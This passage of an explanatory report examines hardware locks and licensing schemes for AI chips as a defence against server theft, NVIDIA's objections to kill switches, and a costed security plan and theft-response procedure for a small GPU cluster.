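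The circuits are small. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

Repeating the block makes it harder for an attacker with laboratory tools to defeat the lock. A focused ion beam, for example, can cut and rejoin wires inside a chip, but each cut risks ruining the logic next to it. If an attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of disabling any one block without damage, and must disable them all, the attack works on about 37 per cent of chips with 1,000 blocks and on fewer than one in 20,000 chips with 10,000 blocks. Petrie writes in one passage that disabling a majority of the blocks is enough, which would improve the attacker's odds.

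This arithmetic also assumes that the blocks fail independently, but a design mistake would be present in all of them. An attacker who found it might not need an ion beam. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block in each chip, including some that don't use random numbers and some that compare long stored secrets instead of using cryptography.

Petrie mainly considers a secret project outside any government, with $1 billion and expert hardware engineers, that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Its budget is 1,000 times what RAND assumes a crime syndicate has for one operation, or $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips. A B300 server advertised at $3 million is $375,000 per chip, so even this project could be profitable if Chinese prices held up. A gang with eight stolen chips and no laboratory would probably have no hope of breaking the same lock.

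Petrie's paper contains a design and an analysis of possible attacks, but no prototype, test chip or trial break-in, and nobody is known to have built the design. Other engineers have built compact circuits for checking signatures and generating random numbers, so the individual components are realistic. Ansari surveyed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and rated off-switches "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

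### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

A more ambitious proposal would control what a chip does as well as whether it runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research-funding agency ARIA, proposes putting the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data going in or out would pass through this processor, which could encrypt it, check it against rules, and sign statements about what the AI chip has done.

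Sensors would detect anyone trying to open the enclosure. A separate circuit would then wipe the secrets inside, including the key that signs the statements. It could also blow many microscopic fuses so that the AI chip never works again. This option matters to a theft victim because wiping alone protects data but might leave a chip that somebody could sell. The circuit would have no remote trigger, so a hacker couldn't set it off from outside. A faulty sensor might still destroy a working chip.

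Thieves who steal a sealed server can use it without opening it, so protection depends on the rules for when its chips will run. These could require a current licence or a successful location check. Whoever controls the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states, can change them with a signed firmware update. The processor could also block the chip if no update arrived for, say, three months. By itself, that deadline would be too long, since it would give thieves three months of computing time on an eight-GPU server, which would cost about $124,000 to rent.

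Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but think strong physical protection could take several years to develop. Early versions might rely on locks, seals and cameras around ordinary servers. Ansari points out that a single guarantee processor is easier to shield than thousands of scattered blocks but creates a single point of failure. Ansari adds that the published designs don't address how much it would slow the chip.

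### What phone locks did to theft

The best evidence of how locks affect crime comes from phones. Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013 to stop anyone setting up a stolen iPhone again without the owner's password. Over the next 12 months, iPhone thefts fell by 25 per cent in New York and 40 per cent in San Francisco, MacRumors (2015) reports. It also reports a 50 per cent fall in London, but that figure covers all smartphones, according to the Reuters passage in iClarified's *Activation Lock Decreases iPhone Theft by 25% in New York* (2015).

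Some thieves seem to have switched brands. New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, said that thefts of Samsung products rose while iPhone robberies fell, according to WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014). IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* reports that early London figures showed a 24 per cent fall for iPhones and a 3 per cent rise for Samsung phones. WNYC's *Robbers Are Grabbing Fewer Smartphones* (2015) reports that New York police recorded a 16 per cent drop in all phone robberies, smaller than the drop for iPhones. These figures are only before-and-after counts, and several came from officials who had campaigned for the locks.

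The lock didn't end the trade. London still had 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024, and about 80 per cent of the stolen devices were working again in other countries. The head of the Metropolitan Police, Mark Rowley, blamed security flaws, according to LBC's *Police push for phone companies to be forced to make stolen handsets*. Apple then strengthened its protection and switched it on by default. LBC's *'You need to give up'* reports that in June 2026 Rowley said thieves or their buyers were reactivating 20 per cent or less. A drop from 80 to 20 per cent is a fall of three-quarters, though LBC describes it as around 60 per cent.

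The effect of this on theft is harder to measure. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) counts 39,793 offences from January to August 2026, 19 per cent fewer than a year earlier. But offences had already fallen by 12 per cent in 2025, and the police were also raiding phone shops and chasing thieves on electric bikes. Carey (2026), in *Apple global security change ‘protects phones from being stolen’*, describes a two-year police blitz in one hotspot. The fall was also no faster over the summer. The police reported a drop of 20.6 per cent for the first five months, and subtracting those months from the total leaves a drop of about 16 per cent for June to August.

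Criminals have adapted too. The Metropolitan Police say thieves now pose as trusted organisations to get owners' passwords, and sometimes threaten the owners. If AI servers had a lock, the employee who can approve a licence would become a similar target.

### What a lock does to resale value

A lock doesn't make a stolen server worthless, because its parts still sell. The expected value is

expected value = chance of unlocking × price when working + (1 − chance of unlocking) × price of the parts

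Suppose a working B300 server sells for $3 million in China or $550,000 in the United States. Suppose also that its ordinary memory sells for $50,000, and its drives, processors, network cards and power supplies together sell for another $50,000. These parts prices are assumptions. The GPUs' own memory adds no resale value here because it is inside the locked GPU packages.

| Chance of unlocking | Value in China | Value in the US |
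|---|---|---|
| No lock | $3,000,000 | $550,000 |
| 80 per cent | $2,420,000 | $460,000 |
| 20 per cent | $680,000 | $190,000 |
| 5 per cent | $245,000 | $122,500 |
| Zero | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The second and third rows use the shares of stolen London phones that were reactivated before and after Apple's changes. A lock that failed as often as the old phone locks would reduce the server's value in China by only 19 per cent. One that held four times out of five would reduce it by 77 per cent. Even then, the server would be worth more than its American retail price, so a lock would have to be very reliable to deter a gang that could sell at Chinese prices.

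The table assumes a gamble is worth its average payoff. Most buyers would pay less than that for a machine that probably won't start, and unlocking it also costs money. But even $100,000 in parts would attract some thieves, who already steal copper wire and memory modules. Rowley expects gangs to break up locked phones for parts and make less profit, and the same would probably happen with servers.

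The lock also has to be widely known. If burglars learn about it only after the theft, the operator has still lost the machine.

### Chips already sold

Nobody can add security blocks to a finished chip, and firmware can only partly substitute for them. NVIDIA would have to write and sign firmware with a lock. Owners would then have to install it and raise the chip's minimum permitted firmware version, so that a thief couldn't reinstall the old one. A server stolen in its crate before the update would stay unlocked. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a robust version would take about six months to develop, but NVIDIA has shown no sign of wanting to develop one.

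The measures an operator can take today don't lock the GPUs. Encrypted drives protect data, and a start-up password can make one server awkward to use, but a buyer can move the GPUs to another machine.

Hardware locks would take much longer to spread. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and a further four years for widespread deployment. If the work started in December 2026, locked chips would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, thieves would find both locked and unlocked chips. If half of all servers had a perfect lock and thieves couldn't tell which, a stolen server would still be worth $1.55 million on average at the Chinese price. If they could tell, they would take the unlocked ones, much as some phone thieves switched to stealing Samsung phones.

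### Ransom, outages and foreign control

Whoever issues licences would become a target for criminals. In either of Petrie's licence designs, a gang that copied the private key could approve its own stolen chips, but it couldn't switch off anybody else's, because the rightful authoriser could still issue licences. To hold honest operators to ransom, the gang would have to destroy every copy of the key, or block the licensing service until current licences ran out. Other designs are more dangerous. If many chips responded to the same secret shutdown code, a criminal who extracted it from one chip could disable them all. So could anyone able to sign a malicious update to a guarantee processor's rules.

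The ransom could be large. NVIDIA's monitoring software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and at November's American price of $7.19 per GPU per hour, that many would rent for about $17 million a day.

In early 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and leaked data that included two code-signing certificates, which other criminals used to make malicious software look genuine. The group also demanded that NVIDIA remove the mining limit from its gaming cards. The certificates didn't control GPU licences, and a key that did would be worth far more to such a group.

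Petrie's precautions include storing keys in tamper-resistant modules, keeping backups in different places, and using separate keys for separate batches of chips. Each licence could also require signatures from several independent parties. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, treats the choice of who signs as political, because whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority. Requiring more signatures means a thief must steal more keys, but it also makes outages more likely. If each of three signers is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a system that needs all three will be down about 3 per cent of the time, and one that needs any two about 0.03 per cent.

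Petrie suggests guarding against network failures with licences that last for days, and with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. But in the embedded design, every block's allowance returns to zero when the power goes off. A cluster that lost electricity and its internet connection in the same storm couldn't restart until new licences arrived, even if its old ones hadn't expired. Burglars have to unplug the machines, which also resets the allowances, so long licences would help them little. But a regulator would need short licences to stop an owner who still has the chips.

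Buyers abroad may see any such lock as a way for a foreign government to control their equipment. Ansari calls the main objection to remote disablement political, because the power to switch off other countries' chips would be a single point of leverage that many states won't accept. China's internet regulator has already demanded documents from NVIDIA about an alleged back door in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. NVIDIA says the chip has no off-switch, so if customers distrust it anyway, they are unlikely to be reassured by a chip that has one.

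### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out the company's opposition to kill switches in August 2025, according to GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025). NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company's GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars, so a flaw in the switch could do harm far outside AI laboratories. Reber compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

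He also cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. The comparison is only partly fair, because the Clipper Chip let officials read private messages, while Petrie's security blocks would give nobody access to data. But both depend on keys that somebody has to guard for years, and this similarity weakens the designers' case.

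Petrie had published two of the three designs before Reber's post, but they address several of its points. A chip with thousands of separate blocks has no single circuit that an attacker can break to unlock it. Requiring signatures from several parties would keep any one government or company from controlling the licences. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor's design to be open to inspection. One possible rule they list would protect certain workloads from ever being forbidden, which might cover a hospital's scanners. They also concede that a global system for controlling chips would have "significant potential for abuse". A version that only verifies claims would, by their account, give states no new coercive power, but it wouldn't stop a thief either.

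None of this fully answers Reber's point about single points of failure. Thousands of blocks protect against someone trying to unlock one chip, but all of them depend on the same licensing service. Petrie also accepts that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work. An operator with one cluster and no past burglaries could reasonably decide that an outage is the bigger risk.

Reber rejects the comparison with phones because features such as remote wiping are optional software that the user controls. That objection does not rule out a lock that the operator switches on and to which only the operator holds the key. Such a lock would deter thieves without giving a government or NVIDIA any control over the chip. Petrie and colleagues' scheme allows the owner to set the rules, but neither NVIDIA nor Petrie has proposed an owner-controlled lock as a product.

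Criminals could also use an owner's lock to demand a ransom. In May 2014, criminals used stolen passwords to lock iPhones in Australia through Apple's anti-theft service and demanded money to release them. A gang that got into a cluster operator's account could do the same to every server at once, so the operator would need a recovery key kept offline. The operator would also have to release the lock before selling a machine. If the company went bankrupt and nobody could find the key, its liquidator would be left with $100,000 worth of parts instead of working machines.

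## A worked security plan for a small cluster

The company in this example is invented. It has ten staff and owns eight DGX B300 servers (64 GPUs in total) in two racks inside a rented cage. It has trained a public model further on its customers' records, so its version of the weights is private. Six outside users rent time on the machines. The servers will arrive this year, and the company has to decide how much to spend on protecting them.

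### What the company could lose in a year

An operator can compare very different crimes by putting them all into one sum:

expected yearly loss = sum, over all routes, of (probability in a year × cost of one event)

The university textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* teaches the same method, but calculates the cost of an incident by multiplying the asset's value by the percentage of that value the incident would destroy. For a stolen server the percentage is 100, and the company also has to rent computing time until the replacement arrives.

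Prices and delivery times vary a lot. The American seller Exxact offered an eight-GPU B300 server for $413,237 in October 2025, while in June 2026 a European reseller listed the NVIDIA DGX B300 at €1,161,141 before tax. The low case below uses $413,000 and the high case $1.2 million, the top of the American price range in December. Supermicro quoted two to three weeks for delivery once it had verified the buyer, and the reseller Viperatech quoted 8 to 14 weeks for standard models. Renting eight GPUs costs about $9,700 a week at November's price, so one lost server costs

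low case: $413,000 + 3 × $9,700 = about $442,000

high case: $1,200,000 + 14 × $9,700 = about $1.34 million

The delay makes up only 7 to 10 per cent of these totals if the company can find GPUs to rent. In a shortage like the one in early 2026, it might have to turn customers away instead.

There are no public data on theft rates per cluster, so every probability in the next table is an assumption. The number of servers lost and the costs in the last three rows (investigation, downtime, legal advice and lost customers) are also assumptions.

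| Route | Chance in a year, low and high | Cost of one event, low and high | Expected loss, low | Expected loss, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of all eight servers in transit | 0.2% and 2% | $3.5 million and $10.7 million | $7,000 | $214,000 |
| Break-in, four servers lost | 0.1% and 1% | $1.8 million and $5.3 million | $1,800 | $53,000 |
| Insider theft, two servers lost | 0.2% and 2% | $0.9 million and $2.7 million | $1,800 | $54,000 |
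| Hijacking over the network | 5% and 30% | $50,000 and $300,000 | $2,500 | $90,000 |
| Outside user with a false identity | 1% and 10% | $20,000 and $150,000 | $200 | $15,000 |
| Copying of weights and customer data | 0.5% and 5% | $200,000 and $3 million | $1,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | | | $14,300 | $576,000 |

Of the figures here, only the one for hijacking has any related survey evidence. A British government survey cited in Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* found that 43 per cent of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. The 30 per cent figure for hijacking is deliberately pessimistic, because phishing was the most common type of breach or attack and most phishing emails don't lead to a hijacked server.

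The high total is 40 times the low one, so neither is a good basis for a budget. Both are also averages. In the high case, the company has about a 95 per cent chance of losing no hardware in the year and a 5 per cent chance of losing millions of dollars' worth. Risky Thinking's *Annualized Loss Expectancy* warns that actual losses can differ considerably from the expected figure. One bad year could close this company, whereas a firm with a hundred clusters could plan around the average.

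### Ranking the controls

The model is more useful for comparing controls. The costs and reductions below are again assumptions. Costs cover the first year and include staff time. Each row shows what a control would achieve by itself.

| Control | Cost | Assumed reduction in expected loss | Loss avoided per dollar, low | Loss avoided per dollar, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery terms and carrier checks | $2,000 | Transit 80% | $2.80 | $86 |
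| Hardware keys for logins, private network | $6,000 | Hijacking 70%, copying 40% | $0.36 | $21 |
| Trackers and an escort | $10,000 | Transit 30% | $0.21 | $6.40 |
| Unannounced inventory, checks on parts leaving | $5,000 | Insider theft 50% | $0.18 | $5.40 |
| Job caps, comparison of GPU use with the schedule | $8,000 | Hijacking 40%, false users 50% | $0.14 | $5.40 |
| Encrypted weights, keys on a separate server | $15,000 | Copying 50% | $0.03 | $5.00 |
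| Identity checks on outside users | $2,000 | False users 60% | $0.06 | $4.50 |
| Tamper sensors, cameras recording off site | $12,000 | Break-in 40%, insider theft 30% | $0.11 | $3.10 |
| The company's own guard post | $262,000 | Break-in 60%, insider theft 30% | $0.01 | $0.18 |

The top three controls and the last one rank the same in both cases, but the order of the others changes. The control in the first row ranks so high because it costs little and covers the year's biggest single loss. It works largely by making the seller bear the loss until the servers reach the cage, so it protects the company but may not stop the thieves.

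Independent evidence supports putting logins near the top. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) finds that most successful attacks still exploit known flaws, weak credentials and social engineering.

The guard post is not worth buying, even in the high case. At an assumed $30 an hour, guarding one cage around the clock costs more than twice the total expected loss from burglars and dishonest staff. The data centre already has guards, and its tenants share the cost.

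The savings from controls that reduce the same loss can't be added up. In the high case, trackers and an escort would by themselves avoid $6.40 of loss per dollar spent. Once the delivery terms have removed 80 per cent of the transit loss, they avoid 30 per cent of what remains, or about $1.30 per dollar spent.

### Three budgets

With $10,000, the company can afford the delivery terms, the hardware keys and private network, and the identity checks. With $50,000 it can have everything except the trackers, the escort and the guard post. Buying all nine controls costs $322,000. The figures below allow for the overlaps:

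| Spending | Remaining expected loss, low | Remaining expected loss, high | Spending plus loss, low | Spending plus loss, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $14,300 | $576,000 | $14,300 | $576,000 |
| $10,000 | $6,400 | $273,000 | $16,400 | $283,000 |
| $50,000 | $3,900 | $158,000 | $53,900 | $208,000 |
| $322,000 | $2,600 | $120,000 | $324,600 | $442,000 |

If the low case is right, the company should settle the delivery terms and stop there. In the high case, the $50,000 plan is the best of the four. Raising spending from $10,000 to $50,000 pays for itself if the true loss is at least a third of the way from the low case to the high one. Nobody knows whether the loss is that high, but a small company that couldn't survive losing its servers has reason to spend more than the average loss would justify.

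The last $272,000 of spending avoids at most about $38,000 in expected losses. The trackers and escort account for a third of that reduction and cost only $10,000, so a company with a little more than $50,000 to spend should add them and still leave out the guard.

The company can improve the plan by replacing its assumptions with quotes and measurements. The seller can give a price and delivery date, an insurer can estimate the chance of theft, and the staff can time how long they take to restore one server from a backup.

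### Failures that undo several controls

Hardware keys protect the computing time and the weights, and a good list of serial numbers helps with the inventory, the police report and the insurance claim. But controls that share an administrator or an email account can fail together.

If one administrator account can enrol new hardware keys, raise job caps and approve the software that may receive the weights, anyone who takes over that account could undo three controls at once. The $50,000 plan's remaining loss in the high case would then rise from $158,000 to about $340,000. The company should therefore split these powers between two accounts that belong to different people.

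An ordinary email account can be just as dangerous if staff use it to confirm deliveries, reset passwords and add visitors to the data centre's access list. An intruder who gets into it can redirect a server delivery or send a stranger to the cage. A phone call to a known person should confirm each of these requests. Staff should recover accounts with a spare hardware key kept in a safe, because an intruder who can read their email could use an emailed recovery link.

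In a company of ten people, the same operations manager might easily order, receive and count the servers, so under the plan the company pays an outside accountant to do the unannounced inventory.

A lapse at the data centre could also cause several of the company's controls to fail at once. NPSA points out that the risk strategies of data centres and their customers depend on each other. The contract should require the data centre to tell the company before it reduces guard cover, changes its security firm or gives a new contractor access to the hall.

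### When renting GPUs is safer

The company could avoid owning any servers. That would remove the three hardware routes, which make up 74 per cent of the expected loss in the low case and 56 per cent in the high case.

At November's price, renting 64 GPUs all year would cost about $4 million. Eight servers cost $3.3 million at the low price and $9.6 million at the high one, excluding power and the cage. With constant use, buying pays for itself after about ten months at the low price and nearly two and a half years at the high one. If the company needs the GPUs only a quarter of the time, renting costs about $1 million a year, and owning them is hard to justify on either cost or security.

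Renting from a well-protected provider is also safer for a company that has no suitable cage or nobody to answer an alarm at night. Renting doesn't protect against stolen logins, and it can make them more expensive because a thief with a cloud account isn't limited to 64 GPUs. The company should therefore set a firm spending cap. It also has to trust the provider's staff with its weights or use confidential computing.

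Owning the machines makes more sense if they are busy nearly all the time or if contracts forbid the company from putting customers' records on someone else's hardware.

### Recognised guidance

According to The Stack, British official guidance divides data-centre security into seven areas: geography and ownership, perimeter and buildings, the data hall, meet-me rooms, people, supply chain, and cyber security. An operator can also compare the plan with Article 21 of the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, which lists minimum measures, and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which sorts security work into six functions.

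| Part of the plan | British guidance | NIS2, Article 21 | NIST function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery terms and carrier checks | Supply chain | Supply-chain security | Govern |
| Hardware keys, private network | Cyber security | Access control, multi-factor login | Protect |
| Identity checks on outside users | No close match | Access control | Protect |
| Job caps and GPU-use comparison | Cyber security | Incident handling | Protect, Detect |
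| Inventory and exit checks | Data hall, people | Asset management, staff security | Identify |
| Encrypted weights | Cyber security | Cryptography | Protect |
| Sensors and cameras | Data hall | Protection of the physical environment | Detect |
| Procedure for the first day | No close match | Incident handling, business continuity | Respond, Recover |

The comparison shows that the plan does not cover who owns the data centre, or its meet-me room, where customers' network cables join those of the telephone and internet companies. The company can ask about both before it signs, and CPNI advises data centres to give customers assurances about the room at that stage.

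Larger customers may ask for a certificate. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, takes a lot of paperwork for ten people. Cyber Essentials, a British scheme covering five basic technical controls, is a more realistic start, though neither certificate would stop a fictitious pickup. Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill* reports that in October 2025 the government asked the chief executives of Britain's 350 largest listed companies to require Cyber Essentials from their suppliers.

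### Legal and insurance duties

The company's size exempts it from much of the law on cybersecurity, but not from the law on personal data.

| Law | Does it apply to this company? | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Probably not | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within a month |
| GDPR (EU) and UK GDPR | Yes, if it handles personal data within their scope | 72 hours to the regulator, unless harm to people is unlikely |
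| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Probably not, but likely to cover a large data centre | 24 hours, then 72 hours |
| State breach laws (US) | Yes, if it holds the kinds of personal data they cover | Varies by state |
| CIRCIA (US) | Probably not | 72 hours for serious incidents |

*Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (EUR-Lex, 2022), known as NIS2, covers medium-sized and larger organisations in listed sectors, including data centres and cloud providers. It also covers some smaller firms, such as one that is a country's only provider of an essential service. *Scope and field of application*, from Luxembourg's regulator ILR, puts the lower limit for a medium-sized company at 50 employees, or €10 million in turnover or on the balance sheet. Eight servers at the European reseller's price would add €9.3 million to the balance sheet. Under the underlying EU definition, a company can exceed one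 of the two financial limits and still count as small. However, partner and linked companies are counted too, so a start-up that belongs to a large group can still fall under NIS2.

The British bill would cover data centres with an electrical capacity of at least 1 megawatt for computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The company's eight servers draw only 112 kilowatts by NVIDIA's figure. The building that houses the cage could well exceed 1 megawatt, and its owner would then have to tell affected customers about an incident as soon as reasonably practicable. The bill had not become law in November 2026, and Baker McKenzie (2026) expected it to take full effect by 2028.

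The data-protection deadline may get longer. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 21 October the EU's member governments backed a limit of 96 hours and a duty to report only breaches likely to put people at high risk. The European Parliament still has to adopt its position before negotiations can begin, so the company should plan for 72 hours. If it handles the records on its customers' behalf, it must also tell those customers about a breach without undue delay.

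The United States has no single equivalent. Every state requires notice to people whose personal data is stolen, and most exempt encrypted data if the key is safe. CIRCIA, a 2022 federal law, provides for incident reports from critical industries. The rule proposed under it in 2024 would exempt most small companies, though an operator should check the final version. Encryption also helps in Europe, where the theft of a server with unreadable data may pose too little risk to require a report.

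Lenders, lessors and landlords are more likely than the law to require theft insurance. Many American property policies exclude theft by employees and the loss of goods handed over because of a trick. A fictitious pickup could therefore be excluded, even though theft in transit is the largest loss in the model. The company should ask for written confirmation that its insurance covers fraud, insider theft, goods in transit and the cost of renting replacement computing time. It must also answer the insurer's questions accurately, because the insurer may refuse to pay if the company claims to have an alarm that nobody has connected.

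### The first 24 hours after a theft

Suppose an engineer opens the cage and finds two servers missing. One person should work on the machines while another makes phone calls. Both need a printed copy of this procedure, because the electronic copy may be on a stolen server.

1. In the first ten minutes, call the police emergency number if the thieves may still be nearby or a tracker is moving. Leave the cage without touching anything and write down the time, since legal deadlines run from when the company became aware of the theft.
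2. Within 30 minutes, isolate the cluster. Block the missing servers at the key server, then disconnect the remaining ones from the internet and the management plane. Leave them switched on, because their memory may contain evidence.
3. Within two hours, use a clean laptop to revoke login sessions, passwords, API keys, certificates, badges and alarm codes. Start with anything stored on the missing machines. If an insider may be involved, tell only the people who have to act.
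4. During the same two hours, copy the logs from the scheduler, the key server, the door system and the power meters to a drive that has never been connected to the cluster. Ask the data centre in writing to keep its camera footage and visitor records, which it may otherwise overwrite within days.
5. Within four hours, compare the remaining hardware with the inventory, down to individual GPUs and drives. Burglars may have taken two servers to distract from a missing drive that held the weights.
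6. Within six hours, give the police the serial numbers, photographs and purchase records, and ask for a case number. Ask American police to enter the serial numbers in the National Crime Information Center.
7. Notify the insurer the same morning, before hiring investigators or repairing the lock, because the policy may require the insurer's consent.
8. By the afternoon, send the serial numbers to NVIDIA, the server's manufacturer and the larger refurbishers. Ask the manufacturer how soon it can supply replacements.
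9. By the evening, tell affected users what is missing, whether their data was encrypted and when they will hear more. Have a lawyer check which regulators need a report and by when.
10. Before the 24 hours are over, encrypt the remaining weights with a new key and destroy the old one. Restart only servers that somebody has inspected, and rent GPUs for work that can't wait.

If an intruder hijacked the cluster without taking any hardware, the company can skip the serial numbers and look instead for accounts and programs the intruder left behind.

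The tenth step goes faster if the company has already decided which work to restore first. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) notes that the NCSC's guidance of 1 October covers recovery to "minimum viable operations", the least an organisation needs to keep working. For this company, that might be two servers answering paying customers' questions while all training waits. The company should rehearse the procedure once a year, preferably on a day when the operations manager is away, and time how long it takes to revoke every key.
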